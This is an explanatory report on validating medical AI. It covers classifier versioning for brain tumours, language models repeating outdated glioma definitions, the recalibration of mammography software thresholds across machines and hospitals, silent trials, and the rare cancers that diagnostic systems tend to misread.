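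Reclassifying a tumour can matter a great deal to the patient. Sill and colleagues examined 96 tumours from a German study of children, which pathologists had first reported as high-grade gliomas. Version 12.8 of the classifier assigned 22% of them to a lower-grade subclass with a score of at least 0.9. The original study had already found that children whose tumours moved from high to low grade on methylation testing did better over a median follow-up of 2.5 years. This suggests that the classifier was often right and the original diagnosis too pessimistic, and that some of these children could have had gentler treatment. However, 2.5 years is a fairly short time to judge a slow-growing tumour.

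The classifier can also include tumour types that the official definitions do not yet recognise. In 2021 the WHO's editors discussed a tumour with a PATZ1 gene fusion but did not accept it as a type, because the literature described only a few cases. Version 12.8 of the classifier has a class for it. Sill and colleagues grade the evidence behind each category from "a", for types identical to those in the 2021 WHO edition, to "d", for groups known only as clusters on the methylation map. A clinician who gets an unfamiliar name from the classifier should check the category's grade before basing treatment on that result.

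The 95% accuracy figure comes from cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train the classifier on most of the reference tumours and test it on the rest. This measures how well the classifier reproduces the labels in the reference set, so it cannot show whether those labels are the right categories for a treatment decision.

A methylation result is hard to interpret later without the classifier's version number. *DNA Methylation Profiling in IDH‐Mutant Gliomas* recommends that reports state it, and warns that a different result on reanalysis may reflect new categories rather than a change in the tumour. If a patient had surgery in 2019 and again in 2026, the laboratory should run the first tumour's data through the current version before anyone concludes that the disease has changed. This needs no new tissue if the laboratory kept the raw file. *DNA methylation profiling improves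 routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours* describes reanalysing all 240 of its samples this way when version 12.5 appeared. The study kept the old cut-off of 0.84, and acknowledged that nobody had fully investigated the best cut-off for the new version.

### Language models and old guidelines

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from text collected up to a certain date. They cannot have learned a guideline published after that date, but they may still answer questions about the subject fluently.

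A recently trained model can still use outdated definitions, because most writing about glioblastoma uses the older ones and is still online. It may mix old and new information, for example by giving the 2021 criteria correctly and then quoting survival figures from studies that included IDH-mutant tumours.

Many products now let a model search for current documents before it answers. This should help if the search finds the right edition, but the model also has to weigh each document properly. The 2021 WHO edition and update 11 differ on some patients, and update 11, though newer, is advice rather than an official definition. A good answer would mention both and explain the difference.

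A clinician can test a model with cases whose diagnosis depends on which edition of the disease classification is used. The four invented patients below all have diffuse astrocytic gliomas. The last three tumours look low-grade under the microscope and have neither IDH nor H3 mutations.

| Patient | 2016 edition | 2021 edition | Update 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead tissue in the tumour, IDH mutation | Glioblastoma, IDH-mutant | Astrocytoma, IDH-mutant, grade 4 | No change |
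| Aged 62, TERT promoter mutation and extra EGFR copies | Lower-grade glioma, IDH-wildtype | Glioblastoma, IDH-wildtype | No change |
| Aged 62, TERT promoter mutation only | Lower-grade glioma, IDH-wildtype | Glioblastoma, IDH-wildtype | Further tests if possible; otherwise a descriptive diagnosis marked NEC |
| Aged 35, extra EGFR copies only | Lower-grade glioma, IDH-wildtype | Glioblastoma, IDH-wildtype | Further molecular tests before diagnosing glioblastoma |

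It makes sense to ask the model each question twice, once with access to current documents and once without, and to have it name the edition it used. If the answers are right only with the documents, the hospital should not let staff use the model without them. Four cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but a single answer of "glioblastoma, IDH-mutant" shows that the model can still use old definitions.

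Old patient records need a separate check. Suppose a model summarises the file of someone who had surgery in 2014, and the pathology report gives the diagnosis as "glioblastoma" with no IDH result. If the model copies only that word into its summary, the old diagnosis will look current. Access to the latest guideline cannot fix this, because the guideline doesn't contain the patient's IDH result. The summary should give the date of the diagnosis and state that the IDH status is unknown, so that the clinician can decide whether to have the stored tissue tested.

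## Testing a system on local, recent patients and setting its threshold

Mammography software usually comes with a threshold chosen by the supplier. Researchers in north-east Scotland tested one such threshold on women NHS Grampian had screened between 2016 and 2019. The software would have recalled 48.3% of them. Resetting the threshold using local cases reduced this to 13.0%, according to a review by Ciurescu and colleagues. NHS Grampian had actually recalled about 5%.

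The software distinguished cancers from healthy breasts well, with an AUC of 0.95. At the supplier's threshold, it flagged 298 of the 303 cancers that screening had found in the test group. It also raised 21,929 alarms, so a reader would have had to check about 74 alarms for each cancer it flagged. At the new threshold, it flagged 277 of the cancers, more than the 261 picked out by the first human reader. It also raised 16,033 fewer alarms, or about 760 fewer for each cancer it no longer flagged.

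The first local threshold stopped working after an upgrade of the software that runs the X-ray equipment. On four of the five mammography machines, the AI system's recall rate suddenly rose about threefold on the date of the upgrade, which was different for each machine. Nobody had changed the AI system, and the human readers were about as accurate after the upgrade as before. A change in the patients is an unlikely explanation, because it would have had to coincide with the upgrade on each machine. The supplier then calculated two thresholds on the system's scale of 0 to 1, about 0.27 for images made before the upgrade and 0.43 for images made after it. The recall rate of 13.0% depends on using both.

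All five machines were the same model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, on which the supplier had not previously evaluated the product. Google's system also raised more alarms on this model than on its predecessor. Ciurescu and colleagues conclude that a screening programme buys one version of a product, calibrated for particular hardware, and that both the version and the hardware will change before the contract ends.

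### Running the system silently

The Scottish researchers used stored images. A hospital can also test a system on current patients without exposing them to its mistakes, by running it in the background and hiding the results from clinicians. *AI as an intervention* (2025), a paper on how to develop and validate medical AI, calls this a silent trial and suggests measuring an early outcome that correlates with the one that matters. In breast screening, the early outcomes are alarms and biopsy results, because it takes years to find out whether fewer women develop advanced cancer.

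British hospitals have used the same approach for software that looks for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes a period in "shadow mode", in line with guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists. Neither radiologists nor other clinicians could see the output, so it could not delay care or influence how anyone read the X-rays. The hospitals' governance teams could therefore approve the test as a service evaluation, and the results went into the system's configuration and safety documents. Hiding the output also keeps the radiologists' decisions independent of the software, so the two can be compared fairly.

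A silent test also reveals routine but important problems, such as images in the wrong format or results that arrive too late to be useful. It cannot show how people will behave once they see the output. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of software for reading tissue slides, notes, for example, that silent deployment can suggest that a tool would save pathologists time but cannot directly establish it.

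*The silent trial* (2022), drawing on a kidney ultrasound project, advises that the test have enough patients to finish within a reasonable time. The number needed depends on what the hospital wants to measure. Every patient counts towards the recall rate, but only patients with cancer count towards sensitivity, and fewer than one in a hundred patients screened have cancer.

### Google's system in London

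In their test on old mammograms, Kelly and colleagues also compared Google's system with the first human reader. Over the 39 months of follow-up, the software had higher sensitivity (54.1% against 43.7%) and slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). It flagged 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the reader, and would have recalled 6.5% of women, compared with 5.5% for the reader.

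The software did especially well with women attending for the first time, for whom radiologists have no earlier mammogram to compare. The first reader recalled 11.8% of these women, while the software would have recalled 7.1%. The software also flagged slightly more of their cancers, though that difference could be due to chance.

Kelly and colleagues then simulated a service in which the software replaces the second of the two human readers. Total reading time fell by 32%, even though the panels that settle disagreements (arbitration) had 60% more reads. The simulated detection rate rose by 18% to 20%, depending on how the service selects cases for arbitration. But old records cannot show what a panel would have decided after seeing the software's output. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes a companion study in which 22 readers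 arbitrated 8,732 cases, and the end result was similar to that of two human readers. This more realistic test supported the saving in human reading time more than the gain in detection.

For the silent test, the researchers connected the system to two of the London services, which together run 12 screening sites. From late November 2023 to early February 2024, a relay computer checked for new clinic lists, replaced the women's identities with codes and sent their mammograms to Google's cloud. The output did not affect anyone's care. Each service started with its own threshold, which the researchers had chosen using 2016 data to catch as many cancers as possible without overloading the clinic.

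After about two weeks they looked at the recall rates. Both were more than twice as high as those of the first human readers, so the researchers raised the thresholds and carried on:

| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Software, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Software, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

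The software was meant to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader and to keep arbitration below 2.5 times its usual volume. Service 1 was exactly at the recall limit. At service 2 the gap was still 5.3 points, so one adjustment was not enough there. Kelly and colleagues also found that the figures varied considerably from week to week, which makes it hard to hit a target using two weeks' data.

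The system's AUC, measured for each breast separately, was 0.98 both in London and on the old images from the same services. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if every score rose by 0.1, even though more women would then score above a fixed threshold. A similar shift in scores seems to have happened between 2016 and 2023.

Kelly and colleagues suspect several causes, among them the newer Hologic machines and a different mix of patients. The human readers had also become more specific since 2016, especially at service 2, which explains part of the gap between them and the software. A hospital should therefore compare the software with its readers' performance in the same weeks, because their recall rate from the year the threshold was tuned may no longer apply.

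The AUC is reassuring, but follow-up lasted only three months. A tumour that both the software and the human readers missed therefore counts as a healthy breast and does not lower either's score. The test shows only that the software usually agreed with the radiologists about the cancers they found.

There were also only 73 cancers among the 9,266 women, 23 of them at service 1. If the software had flagged 21 of those 23, its measured sensitivity would be 91%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 99%. The recall rate is much easier to estimate. Service 1 screened 1,358 women before the adjustment, enough to estimate its 11.3% recall rate to within about two percentage points. Two weeks of screening can therefore reveal a badly set threshold, but estimating sensitivity precisely takes much longer. Kelly and colleagues consider 150 screen-detected cancers the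 minimum for a precise estimate, which would take service 2 about half a year to collect and service 1 more than a year.

Google developed the system and took part in the study with hospitals and universities. Xi and Golden, who both work for Google, write that an award from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research funded the study. The team published the embarrassing recall rates, which counts in its favour. Still, an ordinary hospital will not have the developer's engineers to help when it needs a new threshold. The accuracy results would also be more convincing if a group with no stake in the product reproduced them.

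### A machine on which a new threshold was not enough

In London, the threshold caused most of the problem. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* describes a worse case, from a screening programme in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. The researchers ran ProFound AI, a commercial product, on 22,673 mammograms from machines made by Siemens, Philips and GE. The software scores each examination from 0 to 100. They first found that the best single threshold for all three machines was 23, and then looked for the best threshold for each machine.

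| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all women | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 28 | 74 |
| Women flagged at threshold 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Sensitivity at threshold 23 | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| Machine's own threshold | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Women flagged at own threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Sensitivity at own threshold | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |
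| Sensitivity of two human readers | 83.8% | 94.3% | 95.2% |

Separate thresholds cut the number of flagged women by almost a third overall and helped the software flag two more of the cancers found at screening. But on the Philips machine it still flagged only 27 of 35 cancers, while the radiologists had found 33.

Lowering the Philips threshold further would catch more cancers but would also flag many healthy women. About two thirds of all women examined on that machine scored 4 or less, so a threshold of 5 would flag the remaining third. Some of the cancers examined on it had scores too close to those of healthy women for any threshold to separate them.

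The comparison with the radiologists is somewhat unfair to the software. The Swiss study counted cancers found at screening and interval cancers from the following year. Radiologists get credit for every cancer in the first group, since it contains only cancers they found. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, measured this effect in Sweden. The radiologists' sensitivity was 93% with one year of follow-up, 73% with two years and 54% with three. The three AI systems did worse than the radiologists with one or two years of follow-up and matched them with three.

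This bias can't explain the Philips result, though. Radiologists found 33 cancers at screening on images from that machine, and the software scored 8 of them, on the same images, below even the machine's own threshold. The software missed 4 of 62 in this way on the Siemens machine and 2 of 20 on the GE machine.

With so few cancers, the figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity of 77.1% runs from 59.9% to 89.6%. The researchers also had too few cases to choose the thresholds on one half of the data and test them on the other. A threshold tends to perform best on the cases used to choose it, so performance on new patients is probably a little worse.

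The researchers suspect that the developer, iCAD, trained the software on too few Philips images. An iCAD executive told them that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company has not published the details. Differences in image processing or breast positioning could also contribute. iCAD had licensed the product for all three machines, and the screening programme did not know how much the scores differed until the study. The researchers conclude that a programme may have to stop using the software on a particular machine.

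All three systems that Schurz and colleagues tested did better on Philips images than on GE images, so it would be wrong to conclude that Philips machines are bad for AI. One product's results on a machine are a poor guide to how another product will perform on it, so a hospital has to test its own combination of product and machine.

Research models can lose far more of their ranking ability than this. Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun (2026), in *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, trained five neural networks on digitised American X-ray films and tested them on images from China, India and Britain. Every network lost between 0.165 and 0.320 in AUC. The researchers then tried temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a positive constant to produce better probabilities. It improved the probabilities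 slightly but could not restore the ranking, because dividing every output by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. Commercial systems learn from far larger and more modern collections, so these results don't predict how much ranking ability they would lose.

### Too many alarms and too few

If a threshold is too low, the worklist fills up, arbitration panels fall behind, and readers complain, so a hospital can notice the problem within days and raise the threshold. Until it does, healthy women may come back for further imaging and perhaps a biopsy if the service acts on the false alarms, and some spend anxious weeks waiting for results. Readers who have seen dozens of false alarms in a row may also start dismissing alarms that are correct.

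If the threshold is too high, the software flags few women and the recall rate looks excellent, but women whose tumours it missed get a normal result unless a human reader catches the cancer. Some of them will find a lump months later. In Britain, where women attend screening every three years, others will learn of their cancer only at the next screen. By then, thousands of women may have had mammograms assessed at the same threshold.

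The Swiss figures show that the number of alarms alone can be misleading. At the common threshold of 23, the software flagged 23.5% of women on the Siemens machine, 22.7% on the GE machine and 5.0% on the Philips machine. The radiologists had sent 6.3% of all women to a consensus conference. The software missed a third of the cancers on the Philips machine, but a programme that monitored only the number of alarms would have thought it was working there and worried about the Siemens and GE machines instead.

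A silent test should also count the cancers that human readers found and the software did not flag. Biopsy results for these women arrive within weeks. In St. Gallen, using the same threshold for both machines would have missed 12 of the 33 cancers found at screening on the Philips machine and 2 of the 62 found on the Siemens machine. A difference that large is visible even in a small sample. This count leaves out only the tumours that nobody saw, which the hospital has to wait to learn about.

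The danger when software fails to flag a tumour depends on how the software is used. If it works alongside two human readers, they may still find the tumour. If it replaces one of them, only the remaining reader can find it. Some proposals would let the software dismiss low-scoring examinations without any human reading, so no reader would have a chance to find the tumour.

Separate thresholds can mislead radiologists who see the raw scores. With the Swiss thresholds, a score of 20 triggers an alarm on the Philips machine but is well below the threshold on the Siemens machine. A radiologist who reads images from both, and has learned from Siemens images that 20 is not a concern, might dismiss a cancer on a Philips image. The Swiss researchers want programmes to warn radiologists about this. Showing only whether an examination exceeds its machine's threshold would be a simpler safeguard.

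### Choosing the cases for a new threshold

A hospital that resets a threshold on the wrong cases can make matters worse. Schurz and colleagues demonstrated this by doing it on purpose. They took Swedish mammograms, set the thresholds of three AI systems on unrepresentative selections, and measured what would happen in the full screening population. The changes below are relative to a threshold set on suitable cases, and the ranges cover the three systems:

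| Threshold set on | Used for | Cancers detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE images | Philips images | 11% to 33% more | 63% to 442% more |
| Philips images | GE images | 13% to 33% fewer | 39% to 78% fewer |
| Women aged 40 to 49 | All ages | 19% to 36% more | 130% to 232% more |
| All but the densest breasts | All women | 6% to 7% more | 27% to 35% more |

The extra cancers detected in three of the rows are not a clear improvement, since lowering a threshold is enough to detect more cancers. The second row is the most worrying. With a threshold from the wrong manufacturer's machine, the software would fail to flag up to a third of the cancers it should have detected, and people would welcome the drop in false alarms.

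Matching the manufacturer isn't always enough. Two of the Swedish regions used GE equipment, but the systems still performed differently there. This may be because the machines' models and software versions were not evenly spread over the women with and without cancer in the two regions. Anyone assembling a test collection from an archive can run into the same problem. If most of the cancers were imaged on an old machine and most of the healthy women on a new one, the threshold will partly reflect the difference between the machines.

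The local collection can be much smaller than a full year of screening. Schurz and colleagues compared a full year of Swedish screening, with roughly 40,000 healthy examinations, with a smaller set that contained all 867 cancer examinations from that year and only five healthy ones for each. The results were nearly the same after they weighted the healthy examinations to restore the real proportions. A hospital can therefore gather its past cancer examinations from a given machine, add a random sample from healthy women, and run about 5,200 examinations through the system instead of 41,000.

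Someone also has to decide what the threshold should achieve, and the studies used different rules. Schurz and colleagues set it to match the radiologists' cancer detection rate, while the London study limited extra recalls. The Swiss researchers maximised the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This index counts one percentage point of sensitivity as equal to one of specificity. In their data, one point of sensitivity is 1.3 cancers and one point of specificity is 225 healthy women, so the rule accepts up to about 170 more false alarms to catch one more cancer. Some programmes would find that reasonable, but others would not have the staff for it. Because the choice is medical and financial, the hospital should make it openly instead of leaving it to a formula or the supplier.

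The hospital should test a new threshold on patients whose data were not used to choose it. Kelly and colleagues did this by continuing the silent test for another four weeks, and found that service 2 was still above its target. They caution that cancer was more common among women in the second period than in the first, so the two periods are not perfectly comparable.

Each machine model, each version of its software and each new version of the AI system needs the same check. Finding enough cancers is the hard part. After NHS Grampian's machines were upgraded, so few women with cancer had been imaged on them that the researchers had to supply 35 additional cases to set the new threshold. Kelly and colleagues leave open how often a service should repeat the check when there has been no known change. Detecting unannounced changes is a task for continuous monitoring.

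Small hospitals may not be able to test a system and set its threshold alone. The Swedish data come from a shared platform, VAI.B, which research groups, hospitals and regional cancer centres set up to validate, compare and calibrate commercial systems on images from three regions. Its weakness is that the data are old, because Schurz and colleagues required three years of follow-up and so left out the images from 2019 to 2022. A hospital could use a platform like this to choose a product and a starting threshold, then run the system silently on its current patients for the first few weeks to check whether that threshold still fits.

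## Knowing which cancers a system is likely to misread

Most patients in a local test have common conditions. A system can therefore pass the test and still fail on someone whose disease or background was missing from its training data. A case can be new to a system in four ways:

| What is new | Example | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A rare type or variant of cancer | Merkel cell carcinoma of the skin | The software gives it the name of a commoner condition |
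| A known cancer in people who seldom had it in the training data | Lung cancer in someone who never smoked | The score is too low |
| A harmless condition that looks like cancer | Lymph nodes swollen after a Covid-19 vaccination | False alarm |
| A disease that nobody had described when the data were collected | Lymphoma around a breast implant | The software has no correct answer to give |

A redrawn category such as glioblastoma is a separate problem, since those tumours were in the training data all along under another name.

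Researchers have measured how software handles rare skin and brain tumours, and which breast cancers it misses. The argument that it is likely to misread swollen nodes, implant lymphoma and cancer in never-smokers rests mainly on how classifiers work.

### Rare skin cancers

*Mind the Rarities* (2026) collected 6,354 cases from dermatology journals and counted 2,101 conditions, 1,277 of which appeared only once. Journals prefer unusual cases, so this mix is less ordinary than what a clinic sees. But a developer who wants hundreds of images per diagnosis will not find them for most of these conditions.

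In 2019 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which keeps a public archive of skin images, ran a competition whose test included conditions missing from the training data. Teams trained their software on 25,331 close-up images of eight conditions, then ran it on 8,238 test images, according to *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022). *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* reports that 2,047 of the test images showed none of the eight conditions. The teams knew that the test would include such images, and their software could answer "none of these".

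The 25 best entries gave that answer for only 11% of the unfamiliar images, about what random guessing among nine options would achieve. They wrongly labelled 47% of the unfamiliar images (about 960 of 2,047) as cancer, mostly basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that rarely spreads. The winning team had collected extra pictures of warts, cysts and healthy skin to train its software on what to reject, but it still recognised only 1.6% of the unfamiliar images.

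These algorithms are now old, and the result mainly concerns false alarms. The unfamiliar images mostly showed scars, inflamed skin and other harmless conditions, so the competition did not measure how often software calls an unfamiliar cancer benign. Some later studies on the same images skip the harder task. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* reports a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over all categories) of 0.650, against 0.636 for the 2019 winner, but it excludes the unfamiliar images and acknowledges that this makes the comparison uncertain.

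Suppose a patient has Merkel cell carcinoma, an aggressive skin cancer, and the clinic uses DERM, a system that sorts urgent skin cancer referrals in the NHS. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) lists DERM's possible answers: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma (with an early form as a separate answer), basal cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis (a precancerous patch), atypical mole and benign. Merkel cell carcinoma is not on the list, so every answer would be wrong. If DERM returns "basal cell carcinoma", a dermatologist will probably take a biopsy and the pathologist will identify the tumour. If it returns "benign" and nobody checks, the cancer will be missed.

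A wrong name matters less than what the clinic does next. Most melanomas are brown or black, but some have no pigment. In the ISIC results, the 25 best entries correctly named 71% of the pigmented melanomas and only 46% of the unpigmented ones. They called another 27% of the unpigmented ones basal cell carcinoma and a few squamous cell carcinoma. In total, they labelled 78% of unpigmented melanomas as some kind of cancer, compared with 74% of pigmented ones, so they were no worse at flagging the unusual variant. A wrong name can still do harm, because a clinic may treat a suspected basal cell carcinoma as less urgent.

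*Digital Dermatology* recommends that developers include unpigmented melanomas, nodular melanomas and melanomas on the palms and soles in the training data. DERM's users, by contrast, don't submit lesions on the palms or soles. They also leave out ulcerated lesions, lesions wider than 2.3 cm and all patients under 18. A clinic has to make sure that excluded patients reach a dermatologist by another route.

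Some cancers are common in clinics but neglected in research. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of 37 earlier reviews, found that 15 dealt only with melanoma, which makes up less than 2% of skin cancers. Only three addressed the non-melanoma cancers that make up more than 80%. The review cites pooled results from Jones and colleagues in which AI had a sensitivity of 84.2% for melanoma and 60.3% for squamous cell carcinoma. Neglect cannot fully explain this gap, because sensitivity was 83.7% for basal cell carcinoma, which is also a non-melanoma cancer.

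Newer systems do better on rare skin diseases when developers build them for that purpose. *SkinGPT-X* (2026) tested several systems on 564 samples from eight rare categories, including 115 samples of Merkel cell carcinoma (also called cutaneous neuroendocrine carcinoma). General medical models did poorly, while the specialised SkinGPT-X system came first on all five measures of accuracy. But its developers created the test themselves, and every patient in it had a rare disease. In a clinic, the software would have to pick out one Merkel cell carcinoma among thousands of ordinary lumps.

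### Rare cancers under the microscope

Rare cancers together make up 20% to 25% of all cancers, and more than 70% of those in children. He, Zhou and colleagues (2025) cite these figures in *Boosting Pathology Foundation Models via Few-shot Prompt-tuning for Rare Cancer Subtyping* as their reason for testing foundation models. A foundation model is a large network that learns general features from a huge collection of images. Developers then adapt the model to a particular task with far fewer labelled cases.

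Such a model can be good at detecting rare cancers. Virchow, which the company Paige made with Microsoft, was trained on 1.5 million tissue slides. *The role of artificial intelligence-based foundation models and "copilots" in cancer pathology* describes a test on 6,142 specimens covering nine common and seven rare cancers. *Deep Learning Image Processing Models in Dermatopathology* reports an AUC of 0.949 for all the cancers combined and an only slightly lower 0.937 for the rare ones. However, the test measured whether the model could detect cancer in a specimen, which is easier than naming the cancer.

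He and colleagues first tested whether four foundation models could name 30 types of brain tumour from slides without any labelled examples. The software divides a slide into small squares, compares each square with written descriptions of the tumour types, and looks for the best match. Balanced accuracy was between 0.1 and 0.4, compared with about 0.03 for guessing.

The researchers then supplied ten labelled slides of each type. Their method, PathPT, keeps the squares that the model already classifies as normal or as matching the slide's diagnosis, and uses them to adjust the numbers that represent each description. The best model's balanced accuracy rose by 0.271 to 0.679, a large improvement, but it still got about a third wrong. The researchers included only types with at least 30 slides, so the test left out the rarest tumours.

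For childhood cancers, the best balanced accuracy rose from 0.442 with one slide per type to 0.543 with five, but only to 0.551 with ten. Several types had no more than five different training slides, so the researchers had to repeat some to make ten. A specialist hospital with a few dozen confirmed cases in its archive could therefore contribute slides that developers badly need.

A buyer can also ask how varied the training data was. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* found that models were better at recognising tissue structure when they had learned from more patients and more parts of the body. The link between this performance and the number of slides was not statistically significant.

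### Lung cancer in people who never smoked

The Sybil network estimates a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years from a single CT scan. It was trained on about 15,000 scans from the American National Lung Screening Trial, according to *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction*. The trial enrolled current and former heavy smokers aged 55 to 74. A 45-year-old who has never smoked differs from them in both age and smoking history.

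Sybil does not receive the patient's smoking history, but smoking leaves visible damage in the lungs. If such damage was correlated with cancer in the training scans, the network may have learned to give undamaged lungs a lower score, though this is only a guess. Such scoring would be reasonable for ranking smokers but might be misleading for a never-smoker with a small tumour.

Tests of Sybil outside the original trial give mixed results. *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer* reports an AUC of roughly 0.75 to 0.81 on external data. In *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules*, which used hospital patients instead of people attending screening, the AUC for cancer within one year was only 0.666. The median estimated risk was 3.1% for patients who turned out to have cancer and 1.1% for the others. Sybil underestimated the risk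 for nodules it rated as low-risk.

Many of the hospital scans used contrast dye, unlike the training scans. Among the 121 patients scanned without dye, the AUC rose only to 0.678, so the dye explains little of the drop. Everyone in the hospital group had a persistent nodule, whereas many people at screening have nothing suspicious and are easy to rank as low risk. The hospital patients were therefore harder to rank, which probably accounts for part of the drop.

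None of these figures is for never-smokers alone. A clinic that treats many of them should ask for an AUC calculated only on never-smokers, and check how many never-smokers with low scores later had cancer. Until it has both results, a low score is a poor reason to cancel a never-smoker's follow-up scan for a nodule.

### Which breast cancers mammography software misses

Researchers have directly examined breast cancers that AI missed. A team at Korea University ran Lunit Insight MMG, a commercial product, on the mammograms of 1,082 women diagnosed with breast cancer between 2014 and 2020. A cancer counted as missed if the software did not mark the right place, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Breast360's *Study Identifies Factors that Lead to AI-missed Breast Cancers* reports that the software missed 154 of 1,097 cancers (14%).

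According to ecancer, the software missed 17.2% of luminal cancers, which usually grow in response to hormones, and 9% of cancers with too much of the growth-promoting protein HER2. It missed 14.5% of triple-negative cancers, which lack both hormone receptors and excess HER2. The missed tumours tended to be small and low-grade, with fewer affected lymph nodes, and to occur in younger women. This is partly reassuring, because slow-growing tumours leave more time for someone to find them, but triple-negative cancers often grow fast.

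The researchers judged 95 of the 154 missed cancers to be "actionable", meaning visible enough to justify further tests. Dense breast tissue was the most frequent factor, at 59%, followed by a position outside the main breast tissue, at 23%, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

Dense tissue and tumours both look white on a mammogram, which makes tumours in dense breasts harder to see for human readers as well as AI. According to *A systematic approach to study the effects of acquisition parameters*, the sensitivity of mammography falls from 85.7% in the least dense breasts to 61.0% in the densest. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* compared 15 cancers that only the software missed with 11 that only the human readers missed. Eight of the 11 cancers missed by human readers were in dense breasts, compared with 5 of the 15 missed by the software. The numbers are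 small, but they give no reason to think that dense tissue is a special weakness of AI. For a woman with very dense breasts, an ultrasound or MRI scan may be more useful than another reading of the same mammogram.

Invasive lobular carcinoma is a good test case because it often grows in thin lines without forming a clear lump. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Detection of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma*, published in 2023, found that an AI product marked 80% of 153 such tumours, but only 55% of those where the sole sign was a distortion of the surrounding tissue. The product also averaged 3.9 false marks per mammogram, which makes the 80% less impressive.

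More recent results for lobular cancers are better. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covers 309 women who had cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other. Of the 17 new tumours that were invasive lobular carcinomas, the software detected 16 and the radiologists detected 9. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the software missed 2 of 15 lobular cancers and human first readers missed 6. This comparison favours the software, because a cancer counted as missed by the humans if any one of several readers missed it.

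The results for survivors also show that a patient's history can matter. The software missed 16% of new cancers in women who had been treated with breast-conserving surgery and 8% in women who had had a mastectomy. The new tumours were in the other breast, so surgical scars are not an obvious explanation for the difference. Across all the survivors, the software found 271 of the 309 cancers and the radiologists found 243, so a group in which software does relatively badly may still benefit from its use.

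Very rare breast cancers hardly appear in these studies. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* lists one metaplastic carcinoma, a rare and aggressive type, among the cancers the software missed. One case gives almost no basis for predicting whether the software would miss another.

### Lymph nodes after a vaccination

A Covid-19 vaccine injected into the upper arm can make the lymph nodes in the armpit on that side swell for several weeks. Breast cancer often spreads to the same nodes, and a standard mammogram shows part of the armpit. Images taken before the vaccination campaigns began in December 2020 contain almost no nodes swollen for this reason. Ip (2025), who develops models for early cancer detection at Cambridge, lists the pandemic among the outside events that can make such models less reliable.

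Take an invented group of 10,000 women at screening, 80 of whom have breast cancer. Before the campaign, 20 women have swollen nodes in one armpit. Then the vaccine causes swelling in another 300, including 2 who happen to have cancer as well:

| | Before the campaign | During the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Women with swollen nodes | 20 | 320 |
| Of these, women with cancer | 4 | 6 |
| Probability of cancer, given swollen nodes | 20% | 2% |
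| Likelihood ratio of swollen nodes | 31 | 2.4 |

Cancer is as common as before, but swollen nodes have gone from a strong warning sign to a weak one, and a network trained on old images would still treat them as strong. Raising the threshold for an alert would suppress some correct alerts along with the false ones, because the image does not show why a node is swollen. Retraining could also cause errors. A network trained only on images from the height of the vaccination campaign might learn that swollen nodes hardly matter, and then miss cancers once fewer women have been vaccinated recently.

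This danger is inferred from how classifiers learn, and its size will differ between products. Software that ignores the armpit would raise no false alarms there, but would also miss cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. The ISIC competition did measure a similar mistake in skin images, where the 25 best entries misclassified 44% of scars as basal cell carcinoma. Combalia and colleagues suspect this happened because both are pink.

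A clinician can usually tell whether a vaccination caused the swollen nodes by asking the woman when she had it and in which arm. If the dates and the side fit, an ultrasound some weeks later can show whether the nodes have shrunk. A recent vaccination does not rule out cancer, so nodes that stay swollen need further tests.

### A lymphoma that older records could not name

Breast-implant-associated anaplastic large cell lymphoma is a rare cancer of the immune system that develops in the scar tissue around an implant. Doctors first described a case in 1997, but many learned of it much later. Records from the years in between may well contain cases labelled as other conditions, such as infection or a harmless build-up of fluid. A network trained on those records would learn to mislabel the cancer in the same way.

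Suppose a woman's breast swells with fluid around an implant she received nine years earlier. Mammography software looks for lumps, distortions and specks of calcium in breast tissue, not fluid around an implant. It might therefore flag nothing, and a hurried reader might find that reassuring. This is an inference from what such software is trained to find, not a measured error rate.

Some products, including Google's, avoid the problem by rejecting mammograms of women with implants. That is safer if the implant is recognised and staff know that a rejection does not mean the mammogram is normal.

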